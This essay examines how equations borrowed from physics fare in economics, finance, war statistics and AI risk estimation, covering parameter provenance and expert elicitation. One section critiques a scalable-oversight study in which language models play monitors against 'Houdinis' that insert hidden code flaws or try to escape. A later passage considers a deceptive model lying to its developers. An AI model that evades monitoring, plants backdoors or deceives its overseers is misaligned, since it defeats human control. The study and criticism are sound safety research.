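For decades, most trade economists ignored the equation because it seemed to rest on an analogy. James Anderson derived it from standard economic assumptions in 1979, but few colleagues took notice. His later review, Anderson (2010), in *The Gravity Model*, starts with a world in which trade costs nothing and people everywhere divide their spending between goods in the same way. A country that makes 10% of the world's output then supplies 10% of what every country buys. In general,

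trade between i and j = GDP of i × GDP of j ÷ world GDP

The exponents of 1 follow from adding up purchases, and G is 1 divided by world GDP. In *Determinants of Bilateral Trade*, Deardorff (1998) showed that quite different textbook theories of trade lead to the same form.

Distance comes in through trade costs. Anderson assumed that each country's goods differ from those of other countries, and that buyers switch between them when prices change. Anderson and van Wincoop (2003), in *Gravity with Gravitas*, put his result in a simpler form:

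trade between i and j = (GDP of i × GDP of j ÷ world GDP) × [t ÷ (Pᵢ × Pⱼ)]^(1 − ε)

Here t is the factor by which trade costs multiply the price, so t = 1.2 means goods cost 20% more after crossing from i to j. The elasticity ε, which is greater than 1, measures how readily buyers switch. If t grows with distance to the power ρ, the distance exponent θ is (ε − 1) × ρ, and the derivation gives no reason for it to be 2. For example, θ is 0.9 when ε = 5 and ρ = 0.225.

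Pᵢ and Pⱼ, which Anderson and van Wincoop call multilateral resistance, represent each country's average barriers to trade with all its partners. They have no counterpart in Newton's law, where the pull between two planets doesn't depend on a third. Head and Mayer recount a thought experiment by Paul Krugman to explain why trade differs. If two small neighbouring countries moved from the middle of Europe to Mars, their sizes and the distance between them would stay the same, but they would trade far more with each other because they would have no other trading partners nearby.

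### The 22-fold border

Leaving out the P terms had caused a famous puzzle. In 1995, John McCallum used the ordinary gravity equation to compare 1988 trade between Canadian provinces with trade between provinces and US states. After adjusting for size and distance, he found that provinces traded 22 times as much with each other as with states. This seemed absurd because the US-Canada border is one of the most open in the world.

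Anderson and van Wincoop ran the same regression on 1993 data and found that Canadian provinces traded 16.4 times as much with each other as with American states. When they ran it from the American side, states traded only 1.5 times as much with each other as with provinces. Economists had tried to account for the influence of third countries by adding an improvised measure of "remoteness" to the equation, but this only lowered the Canadian ratio from 16.4 to 16.3.

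The gap between the two sides comes mostly from the size of the Canadian economy, as their example shows. Suppose a small country has two regions and a large one has 100, all equally rich, and each region sells one unit to every region, including itself. A border barrier then cuts trade between the two countries by 20%. Each region of the small country now sells 80 units to the large country instead of 100, so it has 20 extra units to sell at home. It keeps ten and sells ten more to the other region. Trade between the small country's two regions rises from 1 to 11, while trade between one of them and a region of the large country falls from 1 to 0.8, a ratio of 11 ÷ 0.8 = 13.75. In the large country, the units that no longer cross the border are spread over 100 regions, so the same ratio is 1.004 ÷ 0.8 = 1.255.

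Anderson and van Wincoop included the P terms in the equation and estimated that the border reduced trade between the US and Canada by 44% and raised trade between provinces about sixfold. The ratio of these effects is 6 ÷ 0.56, or 10.7. McCallum was careful not to claim that opening the border would multiply trade by 22, and a politician who read his result that way would have greatly overestimated the effect.

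The gravity equation can predict trade well while getting the effect of a policy backwards, because size and distance have such large effects on trade. De Benedictis and Taglioni show this for free trade agreements, using data on 42 countries from 1960 to 2005. One version of the equation explained 82% of the variation in trade and implied that countries with an agreement traded about half as much as they otherwise would. Another version, which added a separate constant for each pair of countries, explained 93% and implied that joining an agreement raised trade by about 30%.

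Several incompatible theories lead to the gravity equation, so its success doesn't show which of them is right. Disdier and Head add that distance reduces trade far more than shipping costs alone can explain, by a factor of about ten in one calculation they cite. Unfamiliarity and cultural differences may account for the rest, but nobody has measured them as directly as GDP.

### Wilson's commuters

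Transport planners also used gravity equations to estimate how many people travel between parts of a city. In *A statistical theory of spatial distribution models* (1967), the British mathematician Alan Wilson derived such an equation using the methods of statistical mechanics, which explains heat by counting the possible arrangements of molecules.

Planners often know how many workers live in each district, how many jobs it has, and roughly how much time everyone spends commuting, but not who travels where. If two suburbs, A and B, have ten workers each, and two business districts, X and Y, have ten jobs each, there is only one way for all of A's workers to go to X and all of B's to Y. There are 252 ways to choose which five of A's workers go to X and 252 ways to choose which five of B's do, so an even split can happen in 252 × 252 = 63,504 ways. If every arrangement of these workers is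 equally likely, the chance that four, five or six of A's workers go to X is 82%. In a large city, nearly all arrangements give almost the same pattern of flows.

Wilson looked for the pattern with the most arrangements among those that match the known totals. For large numbers of people, the logarithm of the number of arrangements is proportional to Shannon's entropy, the formula that Fadli applied to chatbots. Maximising it gives

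trips from i to j = Aᵢ × Bⱼ × workers in i × jobs in j × e^(−βc)

where c is the travel time and β measures how strongly people avoid long trips. The factors Aᵢ and Bⱼ make the flows add up to the right numbers of workers and jobs, and do much the same work as the P terms in the trade equation.

Suppose the trips from A to X and from B to Y take 10 minutes, the other two take 30, and a survey finds that the 20 workers spend 280 minutes in total. Then eight workers from each suburb must take the short trip and two the long one, since 16 × 10 + 4 × 30 = 280. The corresponding β is 0.069 per minute, so every extra ten minutes halves the number of trips. The totals allow only one pattern in this example, but with hundreds of districts they allow a vast number, and the entropy formula selects one of them.

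Entropy is legitimate here because it counts arrangements of real people and jobs, with totals taken from a census and a survey. Wilson needed to assume only that, once the totals are fixed, all arrangements are equally likely. He didn't have to assume that commuters behave like molecules or that cities obey the second law of thermodynamics. His assumption can fail, for instance if highly paid workers in one suburb all work in finance, but planners can then treat finance as a separate group with its own totals. In 1983, Alex Anas gave the formula a second justification by showing that it follows if each traveller picks the best option and tastes vary randomly in a certain way.

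The weak point is the total travel time. Physical law keeps the total energy of an isolated system constant, but a city's total commuting time can change, so if a new motorway opens, planners have to guess the new total or assume that β won't change. In 2005, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecasts with actual traffic on 183 road projects and found that half of the forecasts were wrong by more than 20%. Such forecasts also depend on guesses about population and car ownership, so the errors can't all be attributed to a formula like Wilson's. They still show that predicting traffic after a change is much harder than matching today's traffic.

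### Option prices and heat

Physics and finance have borrowed from each other. In his 1900 Paris thesis, Louis Bachelier described the prices of government bonds as a random walk, in which each small move is independent of the last. He noticed that the probabilities of future prices spread out according to the equation Joseph Fourier had found for heat. Five years later, Einstein published a similar theory of how tiny particles drift in a liquid.

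A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a later date. In *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (1973), Fischer Black and Myron Scholes showed how to price options without predicting whether the share will rise, using an argument that Robert Merton helped to develop.

In a one-step example, a share costs €100 today and will cost either €110 or €90 tomorrow, and a call option gives its holder the right to buy the share tomorrow for €100. Someone who buys half a share and sells one option will have €55 − €10 = €45 if the share rises, and €45 − €0 = €45 if it falls. Ignoring interest, a certain €45 tomorrow must cost €45 today. Half a share costs €50, so the option must sell for €5, whatever the probability that the share rises. At €6, anyone could make a riskless profit of €1 per option, and traders would keep selling options until the price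 fell.

Black and Scholes applied this argument to a share whose price moves continuously, with the trader adjusting the holding at every moment. The result is

∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² + rS ∂V/∂S − rV = 0

V is the value of the option, S the share price, t time and r the interest rate. The volatility σ measures how much the share price fluctuates. If one uses the logarithm of the share price, counts time backwards from the option's expiry and removes the effect of interest, the equation becomes

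∂u/∂τ = ∂²u/∂x²

This is Fourier's equation for heat spreading along a rod, which mathematicians had known how to solve for over a century. It holds here because traders take riskless profits, and the reasoning doesn't involve heat. It stops holding if traders can't trade continuously and cheaply, or if prices jump.

On 19 October 1987, the US stock market fell by about 20%. At a typical volatility of 20% a year, that was about 16 daily standard deviations. Under Black and Scholes's assumptions, a fall that large should not happen even once in the lifetime of the universe.

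The crash had a lasting effect on option prices. An option's implied volatility is the volatility at which the formula gives the option's market price. If the model were right, all options on the same shares with the same expiry would have the same implied volatility. Before the crash, this was roughly true of options on the main US share index, as Mark Rubinstein showed in *Implied Binomial Trees* (1994). Afterwards, options with low strikes, which protect against a crash, had much higher implied volatilities than the others. On a graph, the values form a curve that traders call the volatility smile.

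Even the Black-Scholes formula's good fit before 1987 is weaker evidence than it seems. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that option prices moved closer to the formula during the 1970s partly because traders had started using it. Comparing the formula with market prices is a weaker test when traders use it to set those prices.

Traders still use the Black-Scholes formula, mainly to quote prices. In the formula, a higher volatility always gives a higher option price, so each price corresponds to exactly one implied volatility. Quoting a volatility of 22% is therefore another way to state a price, and it makes options with different strikes and expiry dates easier to compare. This conversion works even if every assumption behind the formula is false, so its success doesn't support the formula's estimate of how likely a crash is. To estimate crash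 risk and price more complicated contracts, banks have turned to models in which volatility changes or prices jump. The same distinction between quoting a price and measuring a risk applied to the Gaussian copula, a formula for joint defaults.

### The sizes of wars

Physicists often find power laws, in which the frequency of an event is proportional to its size raised to a fixed negative power. Lewis Fry Richardson, who helped to found numerical weather forecasting, proposed one for wars in the mid-20th century:

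probability of a war with x deaths ∝ x^(−α)

Quantities that follow a power law have no typical size, unlike those that follow a bell curve. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million Americans would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

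For a long time, researchers identified power laws by plotting frequency against size with logarithmic scales on both axes, looking for a roughly straight line and measuring its slope. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) tested line-fitting on 10,000 numbers generated from a power law with α = 2.5, and fits to histograms gave values as low as 1.19. Other distributions can also look straight on such a plot. A common one is the log-normal, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve.

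They proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. Estimate α and the smallest size x_min from which the law applies. For quantities that vary continuously, if n events are at least that large, α = 1 + n ÷ Σ ln(x ÷ x_min).
2. Measure the largest gap between the data and the fitted law. Then generate many artificial data sets from that law, fit each in the same way, and count how many have a larger gap. If 10% or fewer do, reject the power law.
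3. Compare how probable the data are under the power law and under alternatives such as the log-normal, and check whether the difference could be due to chance.

They applied it to 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws, and 17 passed the second step. The seven failures included the sizes of earthquakes and forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans. After the third step, only one power law was truly convincing, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. The log-normal was ruled out for just one of the 24 data sets. Wars from 1816 to 1980, measured by deaths relative to population, passed the second step with 20%, but a log-normal was plausible too.

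Clauset's newer test, first published in 2018, used the absolute number of battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, α was 1.53, and 78% of the artificial data sets fitted worse than the real one. With this α, wars with at least ten times a given number of deaths are about 3.4 (10^0.53) times rarer than wars with at least that number. Under the law, the expected number of wars among the 51 that are at least as deadly as the Second World War is 0.8, and there was one.

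The test covers nearly 60 years that Richardson never saw, a longer period of new data than most borrowed equations have been tested on. But it isn't purely a test on new data, because Clauset estimated α from the whole period. There is also no agreed explanation of why wars should follow a power law, so it is unclear where the law stops applying. It must stop somewhere, because taken literally it implies that about one in 1,600 of these larger wars would kill more people than are now alive.

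Clauset also asked whether the relative peace since 1945 shows that the risk of war has changed. From 1940 to 2003, only five wars started that had more than 26,625 battle deaths. He simulated many histories in which the risk of war never changes, and 62% contained a period at least as long and as peaceful. If large wars kept starting at the same rate, the peace would have to last about another 100 years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance. These simulations drew the size of each war from the historical record, so they don't depend on the power law. But they can't produce a war deadlier than the Second World War, and the choice between a power law and a log-normal matters most for larger disasters. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman warn that two curves that fit the data equally well can give enormously different frequencies for events larger than any in the data.

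The scaling laws of neural networks are a different kind of power law, because they describe how a model's error changes with the computing power used in training instead of how often events occur.

### Successes and failures compared

The equations that held up resemble physics no more closely than the ones that failed. The positivity ratio, which failed, was taken almost unchanged from its source, including the constants. The trade equation, which held up, doesn't keep Newton's exponent and includes terms that aren't in his law.

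| Equation | Variables | Justification | Constants | Range | Predictive record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity equation of trade | Trade, GDP and distance, all measured | Spending and trade costs | Estimated from trade data | Wide, but θ varies between settings | Strong for trade flows; poor for policy effects if the P terms are missing |
| Wilson's travel model | Workers, jobs and travel times, all measured | Counts arrangements that match known totals | β fitted to observed travel | Large groups; β may shift when roads change | Fits existing travel; road forecasts often miss by over 20% |
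| Black-Scholes | Prices and interest measured, volatility inferred | Traders take riskless profits | Volatility worked out from option prices | Cheap, continuous trading without jumps | Roughly right for index options before 1987, wrong since |
| Richardson's law | Battle deaths, estimated by historians | No agreed mechanism | α fitted to past wars | Above about 7,000 deaths, upper limit unknown | Passed a retest with later wars; a log-normal may fit as well |
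| Positivity ratio | Coded remarks in place of smooth quantities | Words such as "buoyant" | Copied from an illustration of convection | Claimed for individuals and groups of any size | No evidence of a tipping point |
| Fisher's utility as energy | Utility, with no way to measure it | A table of equivalents | None given | Not stated | None until economists replaced the analogy |
| Cusp model of prison riots | Sick reports and similar stand-ins | A theorem whose conditions nobody had shown to hold | Placed by the modellers | Near the cusp point, at an unknown distance | One year of data from one prison |

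## Where the parameters come from

Parameter provenance is the record of where a parameter's value came from. The constants in the positivity ratio came from an illustration of convection, while trade economists estimated theirs from trade data. In the invented example of criminals who use an AI model to break into hospitals, an analyst could have obtained the 5% success rate in five ways.

| Source | How the analyst got 5% | What to check |
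|---|---|---|
| Measured | Hired testers succeeded in 20 of 400 attempts | Whether the test resembles real attacks |
| Fitted | A curve through older models' success rates gives 5% for the new model | Whether the new model lies within the range of the data |
| Elicited | Security specialists estimated it | How well they do on questions with known answers |
| Copied | A study of attacks on banks reports 5% | Whether hospitals are like banks in this respect |
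| Assumed | The formula needed a number | How far the result moves with other values |

The table lists sources roughly from strongest to weakest, but there are exceptions. A measurement on an obsolete model can be worse than a good specialist's estimate. An assumption can be harmless if the analyst deliberately picks an overly pessimistic value. Repeated citation also obscures where values came from. For example, one author assumes 5%, a second cites the first, and a third reports 5% as a finding from the literature.

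### NUSAP

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed the NUSAP notation in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990) to keep a number together with information about its reliability and origin. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is the random error, often expressed as a confidence interval. Assessment is a judgement of the figure's overall reliability, including errors that the spread leaves out. Pedigree describes how people produced the number and what their colleagues think of it, scored from 0 to 4 on each of four aspects.

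| Score | Theoretical structure | Data input | Peer acceptance | Colleague consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Experimental data | Total | All but cranks |
| 3 | Theoretically based model | Historical or field data | High | All but rebels |
| 2 | Computational model | Calculated data | Medium | Competing schools |
| 1 | Statistical processing | Educated guesses | Low | Embryonic field |
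| 0 | Definitions | Uneducated guesses | None | No opinion |

For the 5% from hired testers, the entry might look like this:

| Numeral | Unit | Spread | Assessment | Pedigree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | % of attempts | 3 to 7 | Could be wrong by a factor of three for real attacks | 1, 4, 2, 1 |

The pedigree scores mean that the figure has no theory behind it, the data are experimental, reviewers accept the test with reservations, and the field is too young for a consensus. If the 5% were one specialist's hunch, the second score would drop to 1, and there would be no sampling error to report under spread.

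The scores are ordinal, so averaging them into a single "quality" figure has the same problem as multiplying ratings in a risk matrix. It is better to plot each parameter's pedigree against how strongly the parameter affects the result, a method Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues developed in 2005. The parameters to worry about have a poor pedigree and a large effect.

### Forrester's world model

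Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, built a computer model of the world's population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, he sketched it on a flight home and had a working prototype a few weeks later. He published the results in *World Dynamics* (1971), which forecast that growth would end in decline during the 21st century.

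The economist William Nordhaus replied in 1973 with a paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He counted 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships in the model and wrote that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data".

Nordhaus's main example was population. In an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), he said Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, while almost every empirical study had found the opposite. Nordhaus built a simplified version of Forrester's model and changed this assumption so that population stayed level or fell slightly. The model then produced greater affluence than the world had ever seen, instead of collapse.

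He also objected that Forrester's model had no technical progress and no prices. Past studies had found that the output from a given amount of labour, capital and land rose by 1.5 to 3% a year, which would multiply it by between 4 and 19 over a century. As a resource ran out in the model, its price didn't rise and nobody looked for a substitute.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) answered Nordhaus at length in *The debate on World dynamics*, and their reply on population is good. Nordhaus had taken one relationship from the model, held everything else constant, and compared it with historical data in which several things changed at once. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, much as they had in history. Ugo Bardi, a chemist, also defends Forrester in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). He points out that Newton didn't get the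 law of gravitation by fitting a curve, and that Forrester did use historical data to set some of the model's constants.

But Newton's law then predicted the paths of planets that astronomers could observe. Forrester had only one world to compare with his model, and he couldn't yet observe its future. A rough match with past birth rates doesn't show that the model is right about birth rates, pollution and technology a century later, when conditions lie far outside the data. Nordhaus ran his experiment on a simplified model, so it doesn't prove that the world will be rich either, but it does identify a parameter that determines whether the model predicts collapse or affluence. Neither side had measured that parameter's future value.

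### One correlation for thousands of mortgages

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled mortgage securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and divided the income from each pool into layers. The top layer lost money only if a large share of the pool defaulted, so its safety depended on how likely many borrowers were to default together.

David Li had introduced a convenient way to calculate this, the Gaussian copula, to credit markets in 2000. In its simplest form, each loan gets a score:

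score = √ρ × shared luck + √(1 − ρ) × own luck

Shared luck stands for things that affect everyone, such as house prices, and own luck stands for things like illness or divorce. Both follow a standard bell curve, and a loan defaults if its score falls below a fixed level. The correlation ρ determines how much of the luck is shared.

Suppose a top layer loses money if more than 20% of a very large pool of loans defaults. The formula gives these probabilities of a loss:

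| Correlation ρ | Each loan has a 5% chance of default | Each loan has a 15% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 23% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 26% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% | 27% |

If defaults are rare, raising the assumed correlation from 0.05 to 0.20 makes a loss about 200 times more likely in the model, although the expected number of defaults doesn't change. An analyst could therefore make a risky layer look extremely safe by lowering the correlation.

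There was little data for setting that number. Mortgage securities had hardly ever defaulted together, and the recent records came from years when American house prices were rising. As Nate Silver recounts in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the rating agency Standard & Poor's estimated that a CDO with its top rating, AAA, had a 0.12% chance of failing within five years. About 28% of them failed, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

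These CDOs all depended on the same housing market, so their failures were closer to one wrong prediction than to hundreds. The agencies underestimated both the correlation and the risk of the mortgages themselves, because their data contained no national fall in house prices. The right-hand column of the table shows that when the mortgages are risky enough, the top layer is dangerous at any of these correlations.

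### The Compton constant

In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent AI. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who was said to have calculated the risk that the first nuclear test would set the atmosphere on fire. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had himself calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence.

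The term comes from a paper that Tegmark wrote with three students, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They studied whether a weaker, trusted AI can supervise a stronger one, and modelled this as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. As in chess, each player has an Elo rating, and the difference between the ratings gives the odds:

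probability that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

A Houdini 400 points ahead of the Guard wins ten games out of eleven.

The researchers had language models play four games against one another, in both roles.

| Game | Guard | Houdini | As models became more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy by discussion and voting | The enemy tries to eliminate villagers without being found out | Both improved, Guards faster |
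| Debate | A judge picks the right answer to a question | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | Judges improved, debaters hardly did |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program | A programmer inserts one that passes the usual tests | Both improved, Houdinis faster |
| Wargames | A monitor watches an AI in a fictional company | The AI tries to escape | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly did |

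For each game, "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" gave every model one rating as Guard and another as Houdini, and plotted both against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The expected curve was flat for weak models, then rose in a straight line, then levelled off where nobody can play better. Results from a simple counting game showed all three phases. For the oversight games, the paper used the fitted lines to predict how a Guard would do against a much stronger Houdini.

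A Guard may do better with nested oversight, in which it first checks a slightly stronger model, which then serves as the Guard for an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the researchers multiplied the steps' probabilities of success and looked for the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance. With a general gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.4% in Debate and 9.8% in Wargames, with the other two games in between. A later revision of the paper gave estimates of 13.5% for Mafia and 10.0% for Backdoor Code.

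The Guardian doesn't explain how Tegmark got to 90%, but these success rates imply a similar failure rate of 90.2% in Wargames, though only 48.6% in Debate.

#### What the 90% depends on

Some of the inputs behind these rates are measurements, but the most important ones are not.

| Input | Source | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the games | Measured | The researchers told models to deceive, but didn't train them to |
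| General capability | Measured by votes on Chatbot Arena | Votes partly reflect style |
| Lines relating skill to capability | Fitted | The models' general ratings span only 274 points |
| Results at a 400-point gap | Extrapolated | The gap is wider than the whole range of models |
| Skill keeps rising in a straight line | Assumed | It levelled off in the counting game |
| Each step succeeds or fails independently | Assumed | A flaw that one Guard misses could corrupt the next |
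| Superintelligence is 400 points ahead | Assumed | Nobody has rated a superintelligence |

The choice of a 400-point gap accounts for much of the 90% figure before any experiments are run. Suppose that Guards and Houdinis of equal general capability are evenly matched, and that skill in the game rises point for point with general capability. A Houdini 400 points ahead then wins 91% of the time by the definition of Elo, and extra steps don't help. It would win 76% of the time at 200 points and 99% at 800. The paper doesn't claim that 400 points is the distance to superintelligence, and the Arena scale may not extend that far, because human voters can't reliably tell which of two answers is better once both are beyond their understanding.

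The other decisive parameter is how well a Guard does against a Houdini of the same general capability. If skill again rises point for point, the paper's formula for n equal steps is

success = [1 + 10^((400 ÷ n − A) ÷ 400)]^(−n)

where A is the Guard's advantage in points over an equally capable Houdini. With the best number of steps, it gives these results:

| Guard's win rate against an equal | Best number of steps | Success at a 400-point gap |
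|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1 | 3% |
| 50% | 1 | 9% |
| 76% | 2 | 25% |
| 91% | 2 | 58% |
| 99% | 2 | 94% |

So the risk of losing control could be 97% or 6%, depending on a parameter that varies from game to game. The values for real oversight methods are unknown, and Engels and colleagues say that whether such oversight will work depends on those values.

The researchers have the most doubts about Wargames, the game that gives 90.2%. A third language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped. The researchers warn that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, and that it is premature to draw a conclusion from the high escape rates. But those rates determine how strong Houdinis are relative to Guards in this game, and therefore the 9.8%. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their flawed programs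 worked as intended, and their flaws were no harder to spot.

The general ratings have problems too. *Import AI 411* (Clark, 2025) describes an audit of Chatbot Arena that found a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested as many as 27 versions in one month. If some ratings are inflated, the fitted lines have the wrong slopes.

Clark also discusses the oversight paper in the same newsletter and finds it slightly reassuring. He concludes that a supervisor can oversee a more capable AI system if the capability gap is small and the supervisor can act many times for each of the system's actions. He and Tegmark can disagree this much because the paper describes when oversight works and when it fails, but has no data on which conditions will hold.

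Tegmark's figure also lacks a unit. In the paper, the Compton constant is the chance, p, that one instance of nested oversight fails. The chance of keeping control through k instances is then (1 − p)^k, so at a 10% risk per instance, control is more likely lost than kept after seven. (The paper's printed formula has a sign error that makes the chance of keeping control grow over time.) The 90% figure in the Guardian could refer to one instance, one AI system or the whole future. In NUSAP terms, it has a numeral but no unit or spread, and much of its data input is an educated guess.

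Tegmark is right that "we feel good about it" is a poor basis for building a superintelligence, and requiring a company to publish its parameters lets others criticise them. But averaging several companies' figures wouldn't help if they all extrapolated from the same kind of games.

### The calculation about the atmosphere

The wartime physicists had a much better-defined problem. In 1942, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe, later head of theory at Los Alamos, found this "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller calculation, known as LA-602, in 1946, a year after the first test. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*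 reports that it stayed classified until 1973.

LA-602 compares two rates at each temperature:

safety factor = energy lost as radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

If the safety factor is above 1, the hot air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out. Physicists knew the laws of radiation well, but nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three authors therefore treated almost every collision between nuclei as a reaction, which exaggerates the danger. Even so, the safety factor fell only to about 1.6, according to the summary in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. That was at roughly 100 billion degrees, and no planned bomb could heat a large enough volume of air that much.

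The fusion rate in LA-602 was an assumption, like the 400-point gap, but the physicists knew in which direction it was wrong, so they knew the real safety factor had to be larger. The gap could be wrong in either direction, because nobody knows whether real oversight is easier or harder than Mafia. The physicists ended their report by recommending more research because the argument was complex and the experimental basis thin.

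LA-602 gives a safety factor of 1.6 but no probability. The famous "three in a million" comes from a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. In Buck's account, Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. Three in a million was thus Compton's limit, and Buck gave no calculation for the slightly lower figure.

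In 1975, the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure as an estimate of the risk. Bethe answered that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations.

The number has changed since then:

| Where it appears | Figure | Compared with Buck |
|---|---|---|
| Buck, 1959 | 3 in a million | |
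| Horgan, and later the Guardian | 1 in 3 million | 9 times smaller |
| Engels and colleagues | 3 in 100,000 | 10 times larger |

Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal. The largest of these figures is 90 times the smallest, and none of them can be traced to a calculation.

### Structured expert elicitation

Many parameters of AI risk, such as how many criminal groups would try a new kind of attack, cannot be measured yet, so analysts ask experts to estimate them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends structured elicitation that checks the experts' calibration. The usual steps are to define the quantity precisely, collect each expert's estimate and reasons separately, let the experts discuss them, collect revised estimates, and combine those by a rule fixed in advance.

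The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which the rule for combining experts' estimates depends on their performance. For every quantity, each expert gives three values, which the truth should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The experts do this for the quantities of interest and for "seed" questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows.

With 20 seed questions, about one answer should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value, nine between the lowest and middle values, nine between the middle and highest, and one above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. An expert with 3, 7, 8 and 2 answers in the four intervals scores 0.27, which is fine. An overconfident expert with 6, 4, 4 and 6 scores about one in a million. Experts with good calibration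 and narrow ranges get the most weight, and those with very poor calibration get none.

Studies of expert accuracy show poor results for most individuals and better results for groups. In 2018, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies with 320 experts, 227 of whom had calibration scores below 0.05. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies when tested on seed questions that had not been used to set the weights.

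These results are a good argument for seed questions, but suitable ones are hard to find for AI catastrophes. An expert who is accurate about last year's ransomware losses may have no skill at predicting whether a superintelligence escapes. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of eliciting well-calibrated values as an obstacle to using networks of linked probabilities for AI risk.

The wording of a question also affects experts' forecasts. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the year was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. An analyst who used only one of the questions would not have noticed the discrepancy.

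The best argument for elicitation is that decisions about AI depend on these parameters whether or not anyone writes them down. Others can challenge a written range with reasons and later score it, which they can't do with an unspoken guess.

### AI models as simulated experts

A risk model may have dozens of parameters, and good experts have little time, so some analysts use language models to simulate them. SaferAI, a non-profit, has used both human and simulated experts in its models of cyber risk. Typically, a program prompts a language model to answer as a malware analyst, then as a hospital's security manager, and so on. Each simulated expert gives a range for a parameter, with reasons, and revises it after it is given the others' answers.

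Asking a language model to estimate a parameter is cheap. An analyst can ask again whenever new evidence appears, or reword the question a hundred times to see how much the answer changes. Language models can also forecast well. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions, and the result was about as accurate as the combined forecast of 925 people. Models have improved greatly since then. But those questions had answers within months, and the models leaned towards "yes".

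Ten simulated experts are not ten independent opinions, since one model with one set of training data produces all of them. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation r with one another, their average is as informative as that of

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent experts. For ten experts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. Close agreement between the simulated experts can therefore look like certainty when it only means that they share the same mistakes. Using models from different companies lowers the correlation, though these models learn from much of the same text.

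The model's training text may also contain the number the analyst is looking for. If it includes a paper that assumes a 5% success rate, the model's "expert estimate" of 5% is a copy of that assumption. Seed questions have the same weakness, because their answers may be in the training text too. An analyst can avoid this by using only seed questions whose answers became known after the model's training ended.

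Using an AI model to estimate parameters is also circular when the risk being assessed comes from AI models themselves. How serious this is depends on the parameter. A model's estimate of what a day without computers costs a hospital has little to do with whether the model is safe, and an analyst can check it against past incidents. An estimate of how much the model would help a hacker is more doubtful, since models can misjudge their own abilities and developers influence how models describe themselves. An experiment with real hackers is better evidence for this parameter. Human experts who work for AI companies also have a stake in the answer.

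Asking a model how likely it is to be deceiving its developers is close to useless. An honest model might answer 1%, and a deceptive one would have good reason to give the same answer. If both are equally likely to say 1%, that answer should not change anyone's estimate. Good scores on seed questions don't solve this, because the questions test only what a model knows, and a deceptive model could answer all of them correctly.

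## How step probabilities are combined into a risk figure

In the invented hospital example, the analyst used a single number, 5%, for the chance that a break-in succeeds. But a break-in takes several steps, and specialists usually find it easier to judge one step than a whole attack. Analysts therefore often split a harm into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities together. They then multiply the result by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success. Splitting the harm makes it easier to see where experts disagree, but the rule for combining the steps can affect the risk figure more than any single probability does.

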